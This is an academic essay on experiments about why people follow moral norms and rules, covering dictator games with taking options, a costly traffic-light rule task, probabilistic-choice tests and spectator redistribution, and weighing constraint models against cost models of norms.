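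Guilt is hard to classify as a motive because people usually feel guilty only about what they think is wrong. Someone who declines the chair to avoid guilt is acting for her own comfort, but she would not expect to feel guilty if she did not care whether taking it was permissible.

An experimenter can remove some of these reasons and see who still declines. Anonymity, for example, removes most of the concern with reputation, but an experimenter cannot stop people from judging themselves. Different motives can produce the same choices, so experiments are useful mainly for ruling out explanations.

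### Adding an option to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) paired students at the University of Maryland, gave each of them $5, and gave one member of each pair, the dictator, another $5. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms and never met. In the baseline group, dictators could pass on any part of the extra $5. Dictators in a second group could instead take $1 from the recipient, and those in a third group could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but everyone had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

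| What dictators could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Standard economic theories of fairness cannot explain why giving falls so much when dictators are also allowed to take money. In these theories, people rank final payoffs by how much each person gets and how unequal the amounts are. A dictator who gives away $1 prefers that split to a less equal one in which she keeps everything. Taking money would make the split even less equal, so being allowed to take should not change her choice.

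It is harder to rule out every fixed ranking of payoffs. Someone who thinks selfishness is worthwhile only if she gains enough from it could rank taking $5 first, giving $1 second and giving nothing last. She would then give when she could not take, and take when she could, without violating condition α. But if everyone has a fixed ranking, adding a new option cannot increase the share of people who choose an old one, such as giving nothing. In List's baseline group, 29 per cent gave nothing. His averages imply that between about a third and just under a half of the second group neither gave nor took. The baseline group had only 24 people, so this rise could easily be due to chance.

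The fourth group provides better evidence. It had the same menu and possible payoffs as the third group, so dictators who ranked only payoffs would have chosen the same way in both. But the median dictator in the third group took $4.50, while two-thirds of the fourth group neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Like the professor who votes on the university reform, these dictators seem to have cared about how the outcome came about.

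A constraint against taking what others have earned would fit the behaviour of the dictators who left the money alone. For the groups with unearned money, a model in which people weigh a moral objection to taking against the gain fits better. List notes that nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the most they could take. A strict constraint against taking would have ruled out both. The difference is expected if the moral objection is equally strong whatever the amount, because $5 outweighs it for more people than $1 does.

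In *Dictator game giving*, Bardsley (2008) reported a similar reversal of generosity in an experiment he ran before List's. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley considers two interpretations. People may evaluate an option differently depending on what else is available, or their giving may be an artefact of taking part in an experiment. He thinks his data favour the second.

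List describes how the artefact might arise. Someone in authority hands you money and asks whether you would like to share it, which strongly suggests that you should. Adding an option to take money changes that suggestion. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a commentary, discusses a study in which strangers received gambling chips and could pass some on. None of the 60 people who did not know they were in an experiment gave any away. It concludes that knowledge of the experiment may account for all the giving, but warns against making too much of one study in one population.

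Another possibility is that dictators care about their self-image. A dictator who gives nothing in the baseline has made the most selfish choice available. If she could also have taken $5, giving nothing is fairly decent, and she can think well of herself without giving up any money. A third interpretation is that dictators infer from the menu what is acceptable, much as Sen's guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

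These interpretations differ on whether the dictator is trying to act permissibly. She may give to protect her reputation with the experimenter or to avoid the discomfort of feeling selfish. But if she infers from the menu that keeping the money is acceptable, she may have wanted to act permissibly in both games and changed only her belief about what is permissible.

### What dictators think others expect

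In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) repeated the experiment with 288 students in Brno, Czech Republic, and also asked dictators what they thought recipients expected of them. Dictators started with 375 units, worth €15, and recipients with 125. Dictators could give up to 200 units, and in half of the groups they could also take up to 75. Of the 33 dictators who could not take, 64 per cent gave something, compared with 42 per cent of the 38 who could. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.057), but it is consistent with List's results and with a 2013 replication by Cappelen and colleagues, in which the share of givers fell from 74 to 34 per cent.

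This replication gives no further evidence against fixed rankings in general. When dictators could only give, 36 per cent gave exactly nothing. When they could also take, 42 per cent gave and 32 per cent took the full 75 units, so at most 26 per cent neither gave nor took. The whole fall in giving might therefore be due to dictators who took instead, which a fixed but rather odd ranking of payoffs would allow.

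In two other groups, recipients could decide whether to enter the game or keep their 125 units. Abraham and Krčál expected this to make the game more like real life, where people usually ask for help before they get it, and so to reduce the effect of the taking option. In these groups, the share of givers fell only from 50 to 43 per cent when taking was allowed, which is not a significant change. However, the experiment does not show that letting recipients opt out made a difference, because this fall was not significantly different from the fall in the groups where they could not. The average transfer fell slightly more when recipients could opt out, by about 50 units compared with 38.

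The dictators' beliefs are more informative:

| Game | Average transfer dictators thought recipients expected | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random entry, giving only | 25 | 32 |
| Random entry, taking allowed | −17 | −6 |
| Voluntary entry, giving only | 44 | 42 |
| Voluntary entry, taking allowed | 24 | −8 |

In the first three games, transfers roughly follow expectations, which supports the idea that the menu affects what people think others expect. In the fourth game, dictators believed that recipients hoped for 24 units and still took 8 on average. If falling short of expectations violates the norm, this gap can be explained by a model in which people weigh violations against other considerations, but not by one in which the norm is a constraint. But dictators reported their beliefs after making their choices, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to excuse what they had done.

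Ratings by people who do not play the game avoid this problem. Krupka and Weber attributed the effect of taking options to a change in how appropriate the same gift seems. Ellingsen and Mohlin later used the same method to collect their own ratings, which also suggest that a less generous gift is easier to justify when the dictator could have taken money. In the cost model, keeping the extra money is then a smaller violation, so a person with the same sensitivity to norms gives less.

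Ellingsen and Mohlin also apply the method to lost wallets. People who find a wallet return it more often when it contains more money, although keeping it would pay better. Weighing the violation against the temptation can explain this if the violation grows faster than the temptation as the sum rises. Raters think it worse to keep a wallet with money in it than one without, which partly supports this explanation but does not show that keeping a large sum is worse than keeping a small one. Fines, too, sometimes encourage the behaviour they punish. Ellingsen and Mohlin suggest that a fine makes up for some of the harm and so reduces the violation, which then troubles people less. The ratings give some support to the idea that fines reduce the violation.

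Appropriateness ratings are good evidence about which norm people recognize, but they provide little evidence about why anyone follows it. A dictator who fears disapproval and one who wants to do right would both give less when the ratings become more lenient. Experiments that let dictators leave the game are more helpful. Ellingsen and Mohlin report that the people who initially gave most were the most attracted by an unexpected chance to leave. Someone who gave because she wanted the recipient to have the money would have no reason to leave, but someone who gave because keeping everything seemed wrong, or looked bad, might be glad to avoid the choice.

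### Obeying a rule that only costs money

In a dictator game, the norm and the recipient's welfare are both reasons to give. To separate them, an experimenter needs a rule that benefits nobody. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced a task with such a rule in 2016, in which a figure on a screen walks past five traffic lights. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) simplified the task for a series of experiments with 14,034 participants.

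Each participant moves a circle to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Participants start with 20 units, worth $1, and lose one unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. Participants are told that moving as fast as possible earns the most money, and that the rule is to wait for the green light. Going through on red is not punished and affects nobody else.

About 70 per cent of participants waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about how much waiting and not waiting would earn them, 58 per cent did. On average, rule-followers gave up nearly half of what they could have earned. The result is unusually easy to reproduce:

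| Setting | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's original laboratory study | 62.5% |
| 103 students in a Nottingham laboratory | 60.2% |
| People aged 10 to 20 in a Berlin laboratory | 52.7% |
| 363 Americans on another online platform | 58% |
| 1,251 people in a version with no traffic light, only a cross over a grey area | 59.7% |

Waiting only destroys the person's own money, so no ranking of payoffs fits these choices, even for someone who is generous or fair-minded. The task also removes the usual reasons for a norm. Someone who walks round a neighbour's lawn may only want to protect the grass, but waiting in this task has no such benefit. Participants could still suspect that the rule has a hidden purpose, as one might with the red button that an all-knowing stranger says you are required to press.

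Reputation probably explains little of the waiting. The experimenters knew who the Nottingham students were, while nobody could identify the online participants, yet both groups waited about equally often after answering the questions about earnings. Habit is harder to rule out. The version without a traffic light shows that people are not just reacting to red lights, but they may still follow instructions out of habit. Waiting was 12 percentage points less common after the questions, which suggests that some people wait without thinking, or without understanding what it costs them.

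Gächter and colleagues then studied whether people wait because of what others think. Of 99 people who had not done the task, nearly 80 per cent expected most people to find waiting very appropriate, and 90 per cent expected most people to find breaking the rule inappropriate. New participants then decided whether they would wait, depending on how many others disapproved of breaking the rule. Thirty-five per cent would wait if at most a fifth disapproved, and 56 per cent would if more than four-fifths did.

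These averages combine people who responded quite differently. About a fifth waited whatever others thought, while 29 per cent never waited. Another 30 per cent began to wait once enough people disapproved, and the rest showed no steady pattern. When participants instead considered how many others obeyed the rule, the groups were of similar size.

The people who always wait behave as if the rule were a constraint or had absolute priority. But waiting takes at most 12 seconds and so loses them at most 60 cents, which means their choices are explained equally well if they treat breaking the rule as a cost of more than 60 cents and weigh it against the money. The people who respond to disapproval may be avoiding the discomfort of doing something that others would condemn, even though nobody is watching. Or they may treat a rule as binding only if enough people accept it. Permissibility could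 then still be their motive, because whether they may go through the red light would depend on other people's attitudes.

Other people's behaviour has a similar effect. In another experiment, participants did the task while watching up to six other circles, which repeated the movements of earlier participants. Among participants who saw no other circles, 77 per cent waited. Seeing others wait made hardly any difference, but only 55 per cent waited when all six circles went through on red. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it. In a separate study of 490 people, Gächter and colleagues found that seeing violations made breaking the rule seem less inappropriate but did not make following it seem less appropriate. The examples therefore seem to make people less reluctant to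 break the rule without discrediting it.

A final experiment added ordinary reasons to obey:

| What happens if a participant breaks the rule | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the participant loses all earnings | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance that the participant loses all earnings | 78% |

The 10 per cent chance of punishment had almost no effect. Breaking the rule still paid on average, so one would expect this of purely selfish people who do not mind risk. In the cost model, even a small expected loss should change the choices of people who are nearly undecided, so the result suggests that few participants were nearly undecided. It fits well with a population in which some people treat the rule as settled and others ignore it. But when the chance was 90 per cent, many people who would otherwise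 have broken the rule followed it, and the cost model explains their choices most simply.

One objection is that the participants were obeying the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues reply that they set out to study such obedience, because every rule requires people to do something. This reply is adequate if the question is whether people obey a rule that someone has stated, but less so if it is whether they respect rules as such, since some might obey an experimenter and ignore the same rule on a sign. The online data also come from American workers on a single platform between 2014 and 2018, and Gächter and colleagues did not preregister their experiments.

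If people treat a rule as settled, they may not weigh anything at all. Hoeft and co-authors (2025) suggest that when little is at stake, a legal norm simplifies a decision instead of adding another consideration. They connect this with Raz's view that the law excludes some reasons from being weighed. It would also explain why questions about earnings reduce waiting, since they prompt people to weigh again what the rule had settled.

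### When a choice may not take effect

A different kind of test varies the probability that a choice has any consequences. Chen and Schonger (2022) introduced this method in *Social preferences or sacred values?* to detect people who care about the decision itself as well as its results.

Suppose you can split 10 units of money equally with a stranger or keep it all. Your choice takes effect with probability π. Otherwise, chance determines what each of you gets, whatever you chose. If you care only about your own money, keeping everything is better at every π above zero. If you also care about the stranger, you may prefer either outcome, and choosing the one you prefer is again better at every π above zero, because your choice matters only if it takes effect.

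Now suppose that choosing to keep everything has a moral cost of φ for you, even if chance then overrides your choice. Keeping is worth 10π − φ and sharing is worth 5π, leaving out what you get if chance decides, which is the same either way. You keep the money if

5π > φ

If φ, the penalty for doing wrong, is 3, you keep the 5 when your choice is certain to take effect, since 5 is more than 3. You share when π, the probability that your choice takes effect, is below 0.6, because you then expect to give up less than 3 by sharing, while the penalty for keeping is still 3. The direction in which your choice changes also shows what you think your duty is, because you move towards it as π falls.

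If the choice does not change, the result is ambiguous. Chen and Schonger point out that a person moved only by duty makes the same choice at every probability, as does a pure consequentialist. The method therefore detects people with mixed motives, but it can miss those with a large enough φ. In the example, someone with a φ of 7 always shares, and so does someone who gives permissibility absolute priority.

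The test also needs assumptions about the consequentialist, mainly first-order stochastic dominance. Here this means that if one possible outcome of a lottery is replaced with an outcome she prefers, she prefers the new lottery. Some concerns with fairness violate this assumption, although it seems hard to deny. Suppose she wants to equalize expected payoffs, and the stranger gets the whole 10 whenever her choice does not take effect. If her choice is certain to count, she splits the 10 equally. If it counts half of the time, she keeps everything, because each of them then expects 5. Her choice therefore depends on the probability, although she cares only about who gets how much.

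The test also assumes that a choice has no consequences when chance overrides it. But if the experimenter sees the choice, it can still affect the person's reputation. She then has a selfish reason to share when π is low, because looking generous is unlikely to cost her anything. Keeping overridden choices secret removes this reason, but she may still want to think well of herself. With secrecy, the test can therefore exclude reputation from Sen's four explanations, but it cannot separate moral commitment from self-image.

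The penalty for violating the norm must also attach to the choice, not the outcome. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's formula, it attaches to the outcome, so an overridden choice carries no penalty. Keeping is then worth π(10 − φ) and sharing is still worth 5π, so the probability π does not affect which is worth more. People can therefore count as consequentialists in the test even if they care a great deal about the norm.

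### Spectators and the option to leave things alone

*Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* (Telle and Tjøtta, 2023) reports an experiment in which neither self-interest nor generosity with one's own money can affect the choice. Two workers had each turned down a safe payment of 140 points for an equal chance of 400 points ($4) or nothing. One won and the other lost. A third person, the spectator, then decided how much to move from the winner to the loser.

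In the baseline, 106 spectators typed the number of points they wanted to transfer, from 0 to 400. Another 100 first had to tick either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who ticked the first then typed a number. Both groups could bring about the same divisions, but 12.3 per cent transferred nothing in the baseline, compared with 38.0 per cent in the second group. The share who split the points equally fell from 41.5 to 31.0 per cent, and the average transfer fell from 169 points to 102. In an earlier round with a slightly different procedure, the average transfer fell by a similar amount, from 157 points to 86.

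A fixed ranking of payoffs cannot explain this. A norm against interfering might, since many spectators who moved nothing said their reason was that both workers had accepted the risk. When Telle and Tjøtta had two coders classify the spectators' explanations, the share that appealed to the rules of the game or to having no right to interfere rose from about 11 per cent in the baseline to about 33 per cent in the second group. But the norm would apply equally in both groups, because spectators in both knew that the workers had chosen the lottery. The constraint model must therefore also explain why more spectators followed the norm in the second group.

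In Dietrich and List's terms, the extra question may have changed which properties the spectators cared about. Someone who has to type a number is likely to think about how much each worker should get, and is more likely to think about whether interfering is right if first asked whether to redistribute at all. The cost model can produce the same result if the question makes interfering seem a more or less serious violation, though an experimenter would need separate ratings to show this.

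The coded explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because spectators gave their reasons after deciding, and the coders knew how much each spectator had moved, though they did not know about the two groups. Among spectators who moved nothing, the great majority in both groups gave a reason of this kind. The results therefore don't show whether the question made more people think of the norm or led more people to move nothing and then give the natural explanation for that choice.

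Telle and Tjøtta consider several other explanations. The first tick box may have given spectators an easy way to avoid an awkward decision, or more time to reflect. Spectators may also have taken it as a sign that the experimenters approved of moving nothing. Ticking it saved a step, and those who ticked it finished sooner, but spectators who moved nothing were also quicker in the baseline, which had no step to skip.

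The decisions of only 11 of the 206 spectators determined anyone's pay, so the stakes were also lower than they appear. Spectators knew only that their choices would count "with some probability". By Chen and Schonger's reasoning, people give more weight to any concern with the decision itself when it may not count, so the experiment may overstate how often they would leave a lottery alone if their decision were certain to count.

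A tick box for splitting the points equally would help decide between these explanations. If it increased equal splits as much as the original box increased non-interference, spectators would seem to be choosing whatever is mentioned on the screen. If it had little effect, that would be better evidence that the original question made them think about whether they had any right to interfere.
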